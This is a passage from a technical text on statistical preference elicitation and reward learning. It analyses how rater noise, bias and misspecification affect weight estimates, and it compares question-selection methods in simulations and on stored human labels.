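Raters with different preferences cause a problem for question selection. Suppose half the raters have weights (0.7, 0.3) and half have (0.3, 0.7), all with β = 10. Each rater picks their preferred programme from A and B 92% of the time, but the pooled answers split evenly. A rule that selects questions with nearly tied answers would keep choosing this one, although no rater finds it difficult.

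A learner can still sometimes find a group's average weights by asking each person very few questions. If the probability of choosing an option rose linearly with its score advantage, the share of people choosing it would exactly match what the average weights predict. Asking enough people one question each would then be enough to learn the average, but not any one person's weights. Under the Bradley-Terry model the match is no longer exact, because the curve flattens for large score gaps. If 60% of people have weights (0.7, 0.3) and 40% have (0.3, 0.7), the average weights imply log-odds of 0.48 for A over B, but the pooled answers give 0.34, which is 30% lower. For two programmes that differ only by 0.2 in life-years, the pooled log-odds are only 3% too low. The weights fitted to a divided group therefore depend on which questions the learner asked.

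## How an error in one answer affects later estimates

A procedure that learns weights one question at a time updates its estimate after every answer, including wrong ones. Depending on the update rule and the kind of error, the effect of a wrong answer may fade or persist, or the answer may permanently rule out the true weights.

### The error recursion for ratings

Numerical ratings show the mechanism most simply. Let x be the features of the rated outcome, and suppose the person reports y = x·w* + v, where v is the error in that rating. The current estimate predicts a rating of x·ŵ. A common update moves the estimate in proportion to the difference between the reported and the predicted rating:

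ŵ(t) = ŵ(t−1) + K(y − x·ŵ(t−1)).

The vector K is the gain, which sets how far each weight moves. Write e(t) = ŵ(t) − w* for the estimation error after t ratings. Subtracting w* from both sides and substituting for y gives

e(t) = (I − Kxᵀ)e(t−1) + Kv,

where I is the identity matrix. The term (I − Kxᵀ)e(t−1) is what remains of the old error, and Kv is the error that the new rating brings in.

Suppose the clinician's true weights are (0.7, 0.3), the current estimate is (0.5, 0.5), and the gain is (0.6, 0.15). She rates programme A, with features (0.8, 0.2), at 0.66, which is 0.04 above its true score. The estimate predicted 0.5, so it moves to (0.596, 0.524). An accurate rating would have changed the error from (−0.2, 0.2) to (−0.128, 0.218), and her mistake adds (0.024, 0.006) to that. The estimate of the access weight gets slightly worse even with an accurate rating, because A's score depends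 mainly on the life-years weight.

The update for each later rating multiplies this added error by that rating's I − Kxᵀ, just as it multiplies the error in the starting guess. The added error therefore shrinks only as fast as later ratings provide information about the weights in the direction the mistake moved them, and it stays at full size if none of them do.

If the rating errors are independent, with mean zero and variance σ², the covariance matrix P of the estimation error follows

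P(t) = (I − Kxᵀ)P(t−1)(I − Kxᵀ)ᵀ + σ²KKᵀ.

A larger gain can remove more of the old error, but it lets in more noise. The total variance is smallest when

K = P(t−1)x / (xᵀP(t−1)x + σ²),

and the covariance update then simplifies to P(t)⁻¹ = P(t−1)⁻¹ + xxᵀ/σ². Each rating adds its Fisher information to the total.

This is recursive least squares. Apart from the influence of the starting guess, it gives the same weights as fitting all the ratings at once, without storing them. The Kalman filter adds one step for weights that may change. Before each rating, it increases P by the assumed variance of the change in the weights. If that variance is zero, the two methods are identical.

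### Averaging or tracking

The choice of gain K is easiest to understand when there is a single weight and each rating equals that weight plus noise v of variance 1. The recursion for the error then becomes e(t) = (1 − K)e(t−1) + Kv.

With a gain of 1/t, the estimate is the average of all the ratings so far. After 100 ratings, one that was off by 3 shifts the estimate by 0.03, whether it came first or last. The standard deviation of the estimate is then 1/√100 = 0.1, and it keeps falling as more ratings are added.

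With a constant gain of 0.1, each rating moves the estimate a tenth of the way towards that rating. A rating that is off by 3 shifts the estimate by 0.3, and this shift halves about every seven ratings. The error in the starting guess also shrinks geometrically, but each new rating adds noise. If the rating noise has variance 1, the estimate's long-run variance S satisfies S = 0.9²S + 0.1², so S = 0.01/0.19 ≈ 0.053. The standard deviation settles near 0.23, and further ratings do not reduce it.

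The constant gain is better than the running average when preferences change. If the true weight jumps after rating 100, then 20 ratings later the constant-gain estimate has covered 88% of the jump on average, and the running average has covered 17%. The running average would need more than 700 further ratings to reach 88%.

A Kalman filter uses the expected rate of change to choose the gain that best balances lag against noise. A steady gain of 0.1 is best for a weight that wanders at random with a standard deviation of about 0.105 per rating. The typical error is then 0.32, because the estimate is noisy and also lags behind the weight. For a weight that never changes, the best gain is 1/t.

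### Errors that do not average out

An average of 100 ratings has a standard deviation of 0.1 only if their errors are independent. If the rater also adds 0.3 to every rating, the average approaches the true value plus 0.3 as the number of ratings grows.

With several features, a constant bias can change the direction of the weights too. Suppose the clinician rates both A and B 0.1 too high, at 0.72 and 0.48. The weights that fit these ratings exactly are (0.8, 0.4), or (0.667, 0.333) when scaled to sum to 1. They are 0.059 radians from her true direction, which exceeds a target of 0.05. Rating the same two programmes again with the same bias would not reduce this error.

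Comparing A with B removes the bias if the same rater scored both, since 0.72 − 0.48 is still 0.24. If a strict rater scores A and a generous one scores B, the gap between the scores also includes the difference between the raters. The bias also doesn't cancel if it depends on a feature that differs between the answers. For example, if a rater unintentionally gives longer answers higher marks, the data look the same as if the rater valued length.

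Correlated errors behave partly like a bias. If every pair of rating errors has correlation ρ, the average of n ratings has variance

(1 + (n − 1)ρ)σ²/n.

For 100 ratings with correlation ρ = 0.1, the variance of the mean is 0.109σ², so their mean is about as precise as the mean of 9 independent ratings. Even a million such ratings would give a mean no more precise than 10 independent ones would. A correlation like this arises if a tenth of the noise variance comes from something all the ratings share, such as the rater's mood that day. If the mood is independent from day to day, the mean of ten ratings on each of ten days is about as precise as the mean of 53 independent ratings.

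The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error for a single weight and noise of variance 1.

| Rating errors and gain | 100 ratings | 10,000 ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, gain 1/t | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Independent, constant gain 0.1 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Independent plus a bias of 0.3, gain 1/t | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| Correlation 0.1, gain 1/t | 0.33 | 0.32 |

The covariance formula in recursive least squares assumes independent errors, so it gives a standard deviation of 0.1 after 100 ratings in all three rows with gain 1/t. A stopping test that relies on this figure would stop too early in two of those rows.

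A wrong value of β can also cause an error that more answers do not remove. Suppose a procedure uses weights that sum to 1 and assumes β = 20, but the clinician's β is 10. She picks A over B 92% of the time. At β = 20, that implies a score gap of 0.12 instead of 0.24, so the estimate converges to (0.6, 0.4). Comparing C with D, which nearly tie, causes a smaller error, and the estimate converges to (0.725, 0.275). At an exact tie, each answer has a 50% chance for any β, so the assumed value makes no difference.

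The problem disappears if the fit leaves the length of the weights free. The log-odds for the two questions, 2.4 and −0.4, then give βw = (7, 3), which has the right direction. But a wrong β can still make the procedure stop too early. With near-tied questions, assuming a β twice the true value halves the predicted standard error, so the procedure stops after a quarter of the answers it needs.

Misspecification has a similar effect. Suppose the clinician's true score is 0.7 times the square root of life-years plus 0.3 times access. Near a life-years value of 0.25, the best-fitting weights are (0.7, 0.3). Near 1, an extra unit of life-years adds half as much to the score as it does near 0.25, and the best-fitting weights are about (0.54, 0.46). Asking more questions near either value makes the estimated weights more precise, but the weights estimated near 0.25 still differ from those estimated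 near 1.

Wei and colleagues approximate a nonlinear utility curve for a single quantity, such as money, with straight segments between breakpoints. Their error bound adds the distance between the curve and the segments to the remaining uncertainty about the segments. More answers reduce only the uncertainty, so the method also adds breakpoints. The questions cover only amounts at the current breakpoints, where the curve and the segments agree. At other amounts, a truthful answer could contradict the correct segments and cause the method to discard them.

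### Hard cuts and probabilistic updates

A hard cut removes every weight vector that disagrees with an answer. If each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that 40 cuts are all correct is 0.9⁴⁰, or 1.5%. For the four cuts of the clinician's bisection, the chance is 66%.

If she answers only the first question wrongly, the bisection keeps the angles from 45° to 90°, although her true angle is 23.2°. Three correct answers then narrow the range to between 45° and 50.6°. The procedure's error bound is now 0.049 radians, but the actual error is 0.43 radians. Her answers don't reveal the mistake because they are all consistent with an angle just above 45°.

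Asking each of the 40 questions nine times and following the majority would raise the chance that every cut is correct to 96%, but it would require 360 answers. Wei and colleagues, whose own method assumes nobody makes a mistake, describe an alternative by Bertsimas and O'Hair. It allows a limited number of past answers to be wrong and uses binary "flip" variables to mark which ones. At a 10% error rate, the method would have to allow seven wrong answers out of 40 to cover the true number of errors with 95% confidence. There are about 23 million ways to choose up to seven answers out of 40, so the method uses integer programming instead of checking them all.

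A Bayesian update can recover from any single mistake, as in the noisy bisection. If the clinician picks B over A by mistake, a model that assumes a constant 10% error rate multiplies the odds of w₁ = 0.4 over the true value of 0.7 by nine. One later correct answer to the same question divides those odds by nine, cancelling the effect of the mistake.

The noise model determines how much a surprising answer changes the estimate. C and D nearly tie. Suppose she wrongly picks C. The constant-flip model multiplies the odds of w₁ = 0.8 against 0.7 by nine, as before. A Bradley-Terry model with β = 10 multiplies them by only 1.5, because under that model mistakes are common when two options nearly tie.

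The drawback is that the posterior has no simple formula and depends on the prior and the noise model. Sauré and Vielma, whose work Wei and colleagues also review, approximate it with a normal distribution after each answer, which makes the calculations almost as simple as cutting a polyhedron. Zilberstein and colleagues object that Bayesian methods generally provide no worst-case guarantee. This objection is fair if the error in answers has a known maximum, but a guarantee that assumes perfect answers is of little use when one answer in ten is wrong.

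Maximum likelihood with a Bradley-Terry model also limits the effect of a mistake. With this model, estimating the clinician's direction to within 0.05 radians at β = 7.6 took 106 answers to near-tied comparisons. Reversing one of those answers moves the estimate by about 4/(106 × 7.6), or 0.005 radians.

### One-pass logistic updates

Refitting the model after every answer is slow when there are many answers. With 10,000 of them, the procedure would go through 50 million stored answers, even if each fit needed only one pass. Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient RLHF Pipeline*, use each answer once and then discard it. Their update is

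θ ← θ + ηH⁻¹(y − σ(z·θ))z,

where θ = βw, z is the feature difference, y is 1 if the person chose the first option and 0 otherwise, and σ(z·θ) is the predicted probability of y = 1. The step size η is a constant. The matrix H adds up an approximate Fisher information p(1 − p)zzᵀ from all the comparisons, plus a constant times the identity matrix. If the new θ is longer than the assumed maximum, the method projects it back into the allowed set.

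This has the same form as the rating update, with ηH⁻¹z as the gain. Near the true weights, the error follows almost the same recursion, with Kzᵀ multiplied by p(1 − p) and the rating error v replaced by y − p. The gain falls as information accumulates. Because y − p lies between −1 and 1, one mistaken comparison can move the estimate by at most the gain, whereas a mistyped rating can move it any distance.

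Li and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true θ stays within an ellipsoid around the estimate after every answer. When both bounds are converted to the same norm, their error bound is smaller than the earlier maximum-likelihood bound of Zhu and colleagues by a factor of √κ, where κ is the largest possible value of 1/(p(1 − p)). This compares proven bounds rather than actual errors, so it does not show that the one-pass estimate is closer to the true θ, although Li and colleagues conclude that their estimator is statistically more efficient. For adaptively chosen questions, Das and colleagues had already proved a bound with the same rate for refitting, so the clear advantage of the one-pass method is that it uses less computing time and memory.

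The theorem's settings also produce very small updates. With six features, and feature and weight vectors of length at most 1, the first comparison moves the estimate by only about 0.0006 when z has length 1. For adaptive questions, the method scores outcomes with the average of all its past estimates instead of the latest one. If the first 10 of 100 estimates are off by 0.5 in the same direction, those errors shift the average by 0.05.

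### Mistakes about near ties

In a bisection, a wrong cut misplaces the estimate by at least the distance from the true weights to the cut. For a feature difference of length 1, this distance is roughly the score gap. If people make mistakes only on near ties, each mistake therefore adds little error to the estimate.

Under Bradley-Terry with β = 7.6, the clinician gets the bisection's question at 45° wrong 6% of the time. If she gets it wrong but answers the rest correctly, the estimate converges to 45°, which is 21.8° from the truth. She gets the question at 22.5° wrong 48% of the time, but that mistake alone leaves the estimate only 0.7° from the truth. With a constant flip probability, both mistakes are equally likely.

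With more features, small errors can combine. Suppose a wrong cut excludes the true weights by a distance τ, and a correct cut at 10° to it passes right next to the true weights. In the worst case, the nearest weights that satisfy both cuts are nearly 6τ from the truth. If five perpendicular cuts each exclude the true weights by τ, the nearest remaining weights can be as close as √5 × τ, or about 2.2τ. Wei and colleagues designed their orthogonal rounds to guarantee convergence, but the rounds therefore also reduce this amplification.

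Zilberstein and colleagues avoid excluding the true weights by loosening every constraint by the answer tolerance τ. When an evaluator prefers x to y, the method keeps all w with w·(x − y) ≥ −τ. As long as no answer is off by more than τ, the true weights satisfy every constraint, however many questions the evaluator answers.

Widened cuts also limit how much the procedure can learn. If the clinician always names the better of two programmes, and their feature difference has length at most 1, no widened cut can remove weights within τ of the truth. The remaining set then stays at least 2τ wide, unless it reaches the edge of the allowed weights. To bring the error in the unit-length weights down to 0.05 with six features, the cutting phase of the transplant method runs until the set is at most 0.02 across on the sum-to-one scale. With a tolerance above 0.01, correct answers could never shrink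 the set that far. If the feature difference is only half a unit long, all weights within 2τ of the truth remain, so asking about larger trade-offs reduces the effect of the tolerance.

The guarantee also requires that mistakes never happen when the gap is larger than the tolerance. A Bradley-Terry clinician with β = 7.6 is still wrong 35% of the time when the gap is 0.079, the tolerance used for her earlier. Her chance of a mistake falls below 1% only when the gap exceeds 0.6, and a tolerance that large would make the cuts almost useless. Widened cuts suit people who are reliable when the gap is above some threshold, but they don't safely approximate Bradley-Terry noise.

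Sieving is more sensitive to the tolerance because each elimination adds up multiples of several comparisons. If each comparison can be off by τ, the result can be off by τ times the sum of the multiples. Suppose two neighbours in the sorted list differ by 0.01, and the algorithm uses them to judge a difference of 0.3 in the same direction. It has to multiply the first difference by 30, so an error of 0.079 could grow to 2.4, which is more than the range of scores.

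Zilberstein and colleagues therefore propose capping the sum of the multiples at B. An eliminated outcome can then be better than the best one in the sample by at most Bτ plus the tolerance of the elimination test. But the cap may leave more outcomes in each round, so the original bound on the number of queries may no longer hold.

An error in one answer can also cause a larger weight error in sieving than in cutting, because of the squared-distance identity. With B = 1 and τ = 0.079, one elimination could lose 0.079 in score. This corresponds to a weight error of √(2 × 0.079), or 0.40, because scores change very little near the best outcome. A cut with the same tolerance and a feature difference of length 1 misplaces its boundary by only about 0.079. These are worst cases, and simulated answers with random errors cause much less damage.

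### Many imperfect sources

The constant rater bias in the rating example never averaged out. In *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026) prove a similar limit for an agent that learns from M sources of comparisons, such as annotators, experts and reward models. In each of T episodes, every source compares the agent's behaviour with that of a fixed reference policy. Each source's probability of preferring the agent's behaviour may differ from an ideal judge's, but for every source these differences sum to at most ω over all episodes.

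Shi and colleagues measure regret in terms of how often the ideal judge would prefer the agent's behaviour to the reference. It is the total shortfall from the best achievable probability, added up over the episodes. If the agent knows how its environment works, the regret of their method is of order

√(T/M) + ω,

apart from logarithmic factors and a factor for the number of features. They also prove that no method can guarantee less than the larger of the two terms, up to logarithmic factors. With T = 10,000 and ω = 50, increasing M from 1 to 25 lowers the sum from 150 to 70. Increasing it to 100 lowers it only to 60.

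An ω of 50 over 10,000 episodes allows an average difference of half a percentage point. If the sources are consistently off by five percentage points, ω is 500 and grows in proportion to T, so in the worst case the agent's average loss per episode never approaches zero.

The proof that ω is unavoidable uses two actions. The ideal judge prefers the better action to the reference 55% of the time and the other action 50% of the time, but every source answers 50-50 about both. The agent can't tell which action is better, so on average it chooses the wrong one half the time. Over 10,000 episodes it loses 0.05 × 5,000 = 250, which is half of ω. All the sources here fail in the same way. If their biases were independent, some would cancel in the average, as the effects of mood do when the ratings come from different days. The theorem therefore does not rule out that extra sources can help even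 when they are biased.

Ignoring the imperfection can be much worse. Shi and colleagues construct a case in which a method pools all the labels, treats them as unbiased and acts on optimistic estimates. Its regret is at least of order ω√T, or 5,000 in the example with ω = 50. The method's confidence interval accounts only for random noise, so it may exclude the true value. Adding sources narrows the interval without correcting its position.

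Shi and colleagues instead give each comparison a weight between 0 and 1, which is lower when the comparison tests something that earlier ones barely covered. Without this weighting, such comparisons would have the largest gain, so a biased answer to one of them could distort the estimates most. The method needs an upper limit on ω in advance, and its guarantee may fail if the true value is higher.

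### Early mistakes and later questions

A wrong answer affects only the estimate if all the questions are fixed in advance, but in an adaptive procedure it also changes which questions come next.

Suppose the clinician wrongly answers the first question of the Bayesian bisection with a 10% error rate. The median moves from 45° to 65° instead of 25°. The next three questions test 65°, 53.9° and 47.7°. If she answers them all correctly, the median falls to 38.6°, back on the correct side of 45°. Because of her one mistake, the first four answers give little information about the angles near 23.2°.

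How much a wrong answer affects later estimates depends on the rule for selecting questions. Li and colleagues choose the pair whose feature difference past questions have covered least. This choice depends on the answers only through the factor p(1 − p), so a single mistake hardly changes it. Rules that select near ties need fewer answers when the estimate is good, but an early mistake can result in questions about the wrong region.

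Eliminating pairs can make the effect of an early error last longer. Zhao and Jun remove a pair from later rounds once its estimated log-odds are far enough from zero. If early mistakes push a difficult pair past that threshold, the algorithm asks too few questions about it. The final fit uses new answers to the questions from every round, including the early ones about that pair. It can therefore still correct the order, but with less data than the pair needed. Their greedy rule never removes a pair permanently and can return to it after resolving the others.

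Mistakes can also affect what data an agent collects. When Li and colleagues use their model to answer real users, they only show responses that could still be the best under the current confidence bounds. Once early errors rule out a good response to a prompt, it can return only if comparisons between other responses move the weights back. Shi and colleagues describe a less obvious effect in sequential problems, where the agent must also learn how its environment works. Observations of the environment contain no preference errors, but biased preferences change the agent's policy, which changes the situations it observes. Adding raters does not make the environment easier to learn, because they all judge the same behaviour.

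## Computer experiments with simulated and stored answers

Researchers replace the person with a computer to test how many questions a method needs for typical weights and how much harm ordinary mistakes do, since worst-case bounds don't show either. Some write a program that answers according to weights they have chosen, so they can measure the error exactly. Others reveal stored human labels one at a time, as if a person were answering.

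### Six weights and perfect answers

Before they ran the transplant survey, Zilberstein and colleagues compared six methods of choosing questions. For each accuracy level, they drew 20 random vectors of six weights, tested every method on the same 20, and capped each run at 250 queries. The simulated respondent made no mistakes, and they measured error as the distance between unit-length weight vectors.

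Random questions did not reach the target within 250 queries. Iterative sieving needed more than 100 at the stricter targets, and cuts through the analytic centre needed up to about 50. The hybrid of these two methods needed fewer than either. It also beat minimax regret, a method for limiting the largest loss that any remaining weights would allow, which Boutilier and colleagues applied to auctions in 2004. Attribute-wise binary search needed nearly the same number of queries as the hybrid, and is proven to need at most 35 for an error of 0.05.

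The random method used its answers the same way as the analytic-centre method, so it failed because its questions were random. This is consistent with the earlier formula for passive data, which gave about 570 comparisons as the number needed for an error of 0.05.

Sieving did much better than its theoretical bound of about 20,000 comparisons for an error of 0.05. Zilberstein and colleagues set the sampling constant to 0.5, so each round sorts about 18 grid points instead of the 236 the theorem requires. Sorting 18 points takes around 55 comparisons, so a run that finishes within the cap has time for about four rounds. To get from millions of points to 18 in four rounds, it must eliminate about 95% of the remaining points in each round, whereas the theorem guarantees only half.

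### Adding bounded noise

With perfect answers, the hybrid has no clear advantage over binary search. Zilberstein and colleagues preferred it largely because of a second test, in which the respondent made mistakes. For each question, the program added a random amount between −τ and τ to one option's score, then chose the option with the higher score. The chance of a wrong answer falls linearly from 50% at a tie to zero at a gap of τ. The target error was 0.05, and τ went up to 0.1.

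Binary search lost the most accuracy as the noise increased. The hybrid had 30% less error, and both the hybrid and the analytic-centre method stayed below 0.35 at the highest noise level.

An error of 0.35 is still seven times the target, and a model with that error mispredicts 11% of evenly spread pairs. If the random weights were spread evenly over all vectors that sum to 1, giving every feature the same weight without asking any questions would leave a typical error of about 0.7. On that assumption, the better methods removed at least half of the initial error even with the most noise.

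Zilberstein and colleagues do not explain why the hybrid did better than binary search. The sieving phase is probably not the main reason, because analytic-centre cuts also did well without it. The angle between the cuts is not a good explanation either, since binary search makes perpendicular cuts, which help keep small errors from combining.

A more likely reason is that the hybrid widens its cuts, by 0.01 in the published settings. Binary search asks about each plane once and discards everything on the other side, so it cannot recover from a mistake. Widened cuts overlap, so two contradictory answers about the same trade-off can both be kept. The analytic centre then falls on the side that most answers favour. If three answers put the clinician on one side of a plane and a fourth puts her on the other, the four widened cuts leave a strip around the plane, and its analytic centre lies on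 the majority's side, halfway between the plane and the edge of the strip. A mistake about a gap larger than 0.01 can still exclude the true weights.

The comparison may also be unfair to binary search. Zilberstein and colleagues describe the version designed for error-free answers, whereas Ge and colleagues handle noise by repeating each question and taking the majority answer. With 35 questions and a cap of 250, the search could have asked each question seven times. If a respondent gets a question wrong 30% of the time, the majority of seven answers is wrong only 13% of the time.

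The noise in this test was mild. Near a tie, the least reliable simulated respondent is as reliable as a Bradley-Terry respondent with β = 20 on the sum-to-one scale, compared with β = 10 for the clinician. That simulated respondent never makes a mistake when the gap is above 0.1, whereas the clinician gets A against B wrong 8% of the time at a gap of 0.24.

The clinician would find the hybrid's questions hard. In the cutting phase, the two options are at most 0.3 apart, so their scores differ by at most 0.3 on the unit-length scale. At β = 7.6, she would get even the easiest such question wrong 9% of the time, so her chance of answering all 30 questions in this phase correctly is at most about 5%. The simulation therefore doesn't show how well the hybrid would work for somebody like her.

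### Orthogonal cuts against the standard method

Wei and colleagues also simulated their orthogonal cuts with respondents who make no mistakes. For linear utilities, the method, which is proven to converge, converged about as fast as the polyhedral method of Toubia and colleagues, which has no such proof. Wei and colleagues give a possible reason why their method wasn't faster: each round has to complete all d − 1 cuts, which may lower the average reduction per cut.

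Another experiment applied the method to wireless headsets, where a seller sets a cautious price for each customer based on the weights that are still possible. Orthogonal cuts generally reduced the remaining uncertainty and moved towards the correct signs of the weights more steadily than the standard method, which is useful to a company that has to stop a survey after a fixed number of questions. But the experiment treated all answers as error-free, so it did not test whether orthogonal cuts limit the damage from mistakes.

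### Fifteen weights and an unreliable respondent

Zhao and Jun simulated a much less reliable person. Their respondent follows the Bradley-Terry model with β = 1 and has a unit-length vector of 15 weights. Of the 100 pairs in the pool, 60 are easy, with feature differences of length 1 and log-odds between 0.61 and 1. The other 40 are hard, with differences of length 0.15 and log-odds of about 0.045 to 0.09. The respondent picks the better option 73% of the time for the clearest pair and 51% for the closest.

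This experiment tested a practical version of the algorithm that works in rounds and divides uncertainty by distance from a tie. It starts with 75 warm-up labels and, unlike the version in the theorem, fits the weights to all the labels collected so far. Zhao and Jun compared it with five other rules:

- random choice
- the pair closest to a tie under the current estimate, known as uncertainty sampling
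- the first pair in a shuffled list whose lower confidence limit is below a threshold, known as selective sampling
- the pair with the highest prediction variance, as Das and colleagues propose
- the pair that most increases the determinant of the Fisher information (D-optimal design)

The score was the share of pairs that a method could certify, meaning that the estimated log-odds were further from zero than their estimated uncertainty. The new algorithm certified more pairs than each of the five other rules after both 10,048 and 20,000 labels.

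Uncertainty sampling did much worse than the other methods. It used most of its labels on the hard pairs, which vary in only two of the 15 directions, so it learned little about the other 13. The hard pairs are also near ties between two similar options, and near ties of that kind carry little information. One answer about an easy pair carries 35 to 40 times as much Fisher information as one about a hard pair. Even when only the hard pairs matter, it may be better to ask about easy pairs that test the same weights.

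This result differs from the transplant simulation, where 50 answers were enough, largely because the respondent there made no errors. The earlier formula for near-tied questions gives a typical error of about 0.2 in 15 weights even after 20,000 answers at β = 1. A better selection rule can't make up for a respondent who gets even the clearest question wrong more than a quarter of the time.

The share of certified pairs is a weak measure of success, though, because a pair counts as certified even if the estimate has it in the wrong order. The measure also favours Zhao and Jun's algorithm, which they designed to move intervals away from zero. They know the true order of every pair in this simulation, so they could have reported the share of pairs in the correct order, which would have been a more neutral test.

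### Respondents who fit the model

Only simulations can measure weight error directly, because nobody knows a real person's true weights. They also let researchers compare algorithms fairly, under the same conditions. But the simulated respondents used by Zilberstein and colleagues and by Zhao and Jun all have exactly linear preferences, so these experiments can't show how well the methods work when preferences are nonlinear.

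The simulated errors also fit the methods' assumptions. The transplant simulation has a maximum error, which suits widened cuts, and Zhao and Jun fit a logistic model to answers that a logistic model generated. Neither simulated respondent gets tired, changes their mind or favours the option on the left. Zilberstein and colleagues also tuned their algorithm's settings on simulated answers. A method tuned this way may do less well with people whose mistakes follow a different pattern.

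A method that needs, say, 50 queries in a simulation with a perfectly consistent respondent will therefore probably need more to reach the same accuracy with a real person who has the same weights. The ranking of the methods may also change, as it did between uncertainty sampling and the others when near ties were uninformative.

### Replaying human labels

An experiment with stored labels doesn't need to assume that people follow the model. Zhao and Jun tested their greedy rule on Anthropic's helpful and harmless data, in which people chose between two responses from a language model. They passed the text through Gemma 2, a small open language model from Google, to obtain features, then fitted a linear reward on those features without changing Gemma 2.

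Zhao and Jun used a version of Gemma 2 that represents text with 2,304 numbers, so the reward has thousands of weights instead of six or 15. With fewer labels than weights, some changes to the weights would not affect the prediction for any labelled pair. Nobody can expect to recover the weights from a few thousand labels, and human labels have no known true weights for comparison. They therefore measured how often the model's predictions matched the stored labels on held-out pairs.

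Each method chose 50 pairs at a time, received their labels and refitted the weights. The results are averages over 50 runs with different training and test splits. The greedy rule was consistently more accurate than the same five alternatives, including random choice. D-optimal design did well at first but then improved slowly. Uncertainty sampling eventually came close to the greedy rule after a slow start.

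This pattern fits the greedy rule's formula. Early on, all the confidence intervals are wide and the rule mostly explores, like D-optimal design. Later, it concentrates on pairs whose order is still in doubt, like uncertainty sampling.

D-optimal design may fall behind because it keeps reducing uncertainty about every weight, including weights that no longer affect the order of any pair. Zhao and Jun instead attribute this to the method making no use of the labels. But the rule as they define it weights each pair by p(1 − p) under the current estimate, which is fitted to the labels, so it does use them, though only weakly when most predictions are moderate.

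Errors in the test labels make such gains look smaller than they are. Suppose a quarter of the stored labels are wrong, independently of the model's own errors. A reward model that orders 90% of pairs correctly would agree with 70% of the labels, and one that orders 95% correctly would agree with 72.5%, so an improvement of five percentage points would be measured as 2.5.

### Choosing among eight responses

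A reward model often has to pick the best of several responses, so Zhao and Jun ran a second test on 1,000 held-out prompts. A different language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, wrote eight responses to each prompt. Zhao and Jun used the learned reward to choose one, and two larger reward models scored the choice. The runs used 50 random seeds and three labelling budgets.

The score compares how much the greedy rule and a rival each gain over picking a response at random. For example, if random responses average 1.00, the rival's choices average 1.20 and the greedy rule's average 1.22, the relative improvement is 10%. By this measure, the greedy rule did better than all five rivals with both judges. The improvement was largest over selective sampling and smaller over D-optimal design.

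Some of the confidence intervals included zero, so not every comparison is convincing on its own. The measure can also make a small difference look large. If the rival gains only 0.02 over random responses, an extra 0.01 counts as a 50% improvement. The judges are models trained to predict preferences, so the test measures agreement with those models, and people might choose differently.

### Questions that nobody answered

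With stored labels, a method can only use questions that somebody has already answered. It must select the best pair in the pool because it can't construct an ideal near tie between two very different outcomes. Experiments with stored labels may therefore underestimate how well adaptive questions could work in a live survey where the designer controls the options.

With stored answers, an experimenter also can't repeat a question and get an independent answer. In the data that Zhao and Jun used, each pair has one fixed label, so the randomness in their results comes from the train-test splits. Their round-based algorithm often needs several answers about the same pair, and they tested it only on simulated data. The greedy rule is easier to test on stored answers because it can move on to a different pair that tests similar weights.

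A fixed pool also limits the possible gain from active selection. Once active and random selection have both labelled every pair in the pool, they have the same data and their fitted models are identical, so the advantage of active selection must shrink to zero as the budget approaches the size of the pool. A larger pool would give the selection rule more choice and could produce a larger gain with the same number of labels.

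Random splits also make the held-out pairs resemble the training pairs. If the original data never tested some trade-off, neither the training nor the test labels would reveal the gap. Pukdee and colleagues found that accuracy fell when they trained and tested on different data sets, which suggests that this resemblance matters.

### Letting a reward model answer

An existing reward model can label any pair on request, so an experiment need not be limited to a fixed pool. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) used this method to compare eight selection rules on prompts from Anthropic's helpful and harmless data sets. There were 40,000 training prompts with ten responses each, and 2,000 test prompts with 500 responses each. The features came from three open language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters.

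In each round, the researchers drew 500 prompts, which gave 22,500 possible comparisons between responses to the same prompt. Each rule selected 125 to 1,000 pairs from a random sample of 20,000. After the "golden" reward model labelled these pairs, the researchers retrained and tested their own reward network.

The experiments measured accuracy in two ways. The first was the rank correlation between the learned scores and the golden scores for the 500 responses to each test prompt. The second was the golden score of the response that the learned model ranked highest.

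Two versions of D-optimal design performed best on both measures and varied least between runs. One version considers only the new batch, while the other also counts the information from earlier answers. The other methods included uncertainty sampling and a rule that chooses the pair with the largest predicted reward gap. That rule tends to produce answers the model could already predict.

Both D-optimal versions did better with smaller batches, whereas the other methods showed no clear trend. This may be partly due to how Shen and colleagues choose a batch. Checking every possible batch would take far too long, so they score each pair by its own contribution to the determinant for the whole candidate pool and take the pairs with the highest scores. Two nearly identical pairs can then both enter the batch, although the second adds little once the first has a label. With small batches, the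 method refits the model and draws new candidates more often, so it wastes fewer labels on near-duplicates. Frequent updates are practical because retraining on 10,000 labels took only a few minutes.

Shen and colleagues also allowed comparisons between responses to different prompts. This usually improved the results for the same number of labels, and uncertainty sampling improved the most. A reward model can make these comparisons as easily as any others because it gives every response a numerical score, but a person might struggle to say whether a good recipe is better than a mediocre answer about tax. The saving in labels may therefore be smaller with human annotators, who could make more mistakes or need more time for each comparison.

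The golden model also scores responses more consistently than people do, and its scores come from the same kind of system that the experiment trains. The experiment shows that D-optimal design is good at reproducing one reward model's ranking, which is easier than learning from annotators who disagree.

### When the features change too

In this experiment, a network with three hidden layers transforms the language model's output, and a final linear layer turns the result into a score. The reward is therefore linear in the last hidden layer's output but not in the original features. The D-optimal rule uses that output as φ(x) and the final layer's weights as w. It treats φ as fixed, even though Shen and colleagues retrain the whole network after each batch.

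Measuring weight error requires features with a fixed scale, which retraining removes. Retraining could, for example, double the life-years feature and halve its weight without changing any score. Because the same preferences can have different weights, distances between weight vectors from different rounds mean little, and an accuracy target such as ε = 0.05 no longer applies. Rankings and the quality of the chosen response are still meaningful measures.

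The information from past answers changes as well, because a comparison that tested one direction under the old features may test another under the new ones. The learner therefore has to recompute the Fisher information of all the earlier answers. Even then, the Fisher information matrix measures only uncertainty about the last layer, so the weights can appear well determined when the features are still poor. The guarantees for linear rewards no longer hold, because they apply only when the learner knows φ in advance.

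Zhao and Jun froze their features so that the experiment would match their theory. With human labels, they found that D-optimal design soon stopped improving and uncertainty sampling eventually came close to the best method. Shen and colleagues retrained the features and used labels from a reward model, and in their results D-optimal design stayed ahead of uncertainty sampling. Varied comparisons may be more valuable while a network is still learning its features, because they cover more of the space of responses. But the experiments also differ in their labels, candidate pairs and accuracy measures, so they can't show how much of the difference in results comes from retraining.

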